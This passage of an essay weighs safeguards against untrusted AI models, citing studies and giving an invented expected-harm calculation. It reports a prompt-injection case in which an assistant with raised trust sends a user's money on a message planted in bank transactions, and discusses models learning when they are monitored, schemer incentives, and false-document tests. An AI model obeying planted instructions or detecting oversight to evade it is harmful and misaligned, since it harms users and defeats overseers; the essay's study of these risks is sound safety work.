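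A model can also trust the wrong people. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to raise or lower a model's trust by adjusting its internal activity while it works. In one example, an assistant is adding up a user's spending when it finds a message planted among the bank transactions, telling it to send money to a stranger. The assistant sent the money when its trust was turned up, but when its trust was turned down it noticed the trick, ignored the message and finished adding up the spending. So a wary assistant can still be helpful, even though the distrustful copies wrecked their groups' shared resource.

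Brennan and Buchanan's argument about the worst officials applies to AI with one change. A government employs many officials, a few of whom may be knaves. A developer may run millions of copies of one model, and if one copy is a knave, the others probably are too. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is a knave, which would do harm of 100 without safeguards and 10 with them. A trustworthy model does no harm, but there is a chance *q* that the safeguards themselves turn it into a knave. Expected harm is 5 without safeguards, and with them it is

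0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × *q* × 10 = 0.5 + 9.5*q*

The safeguards are worth having unless *q* is above about 47 percent. If the model had only a 1 percent chance of being a knave to begin with, the break-even point would fall to about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *q*. But none of these experiments suggests that merely guarding against a model is likely to corrupt it. The clearest damage came from documents that described exploitation at length, and from training that rewarded cheating or taught a model to follow its grader.

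A developer can also check a model's work without filling its training with accusations, whereas a fire commissioner can't limit sick leave without his firefighters hearing about it. Developers may not be able to keep the checks secret, because models learn from public text about how they are monitored. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might filter out the most detailed of these discussions, since they could help a model work out when someone is watching. But the same filter would make it harder for a model to learn why the monitoring exists, which Anthropic hopes its constitution will explain.

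Caution and cooperation can also go together. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems some of the things they seem to want when these are easy to provide, as a high score might be. A system would lose these rewards if developers caught it acting dangerously, so a knave would have a reason to behave. Redwood also hopes that the scheme would set a cooperative precedent and make systems more willing to reveal unintended motives. Much of this depends on the model believing that developers will keep their promises. Højmark and colleagues trained o3 on documents they knew to be false in order to measure what it was really after, and a model that learns such tests are common has some reason to doubt developers' promises.
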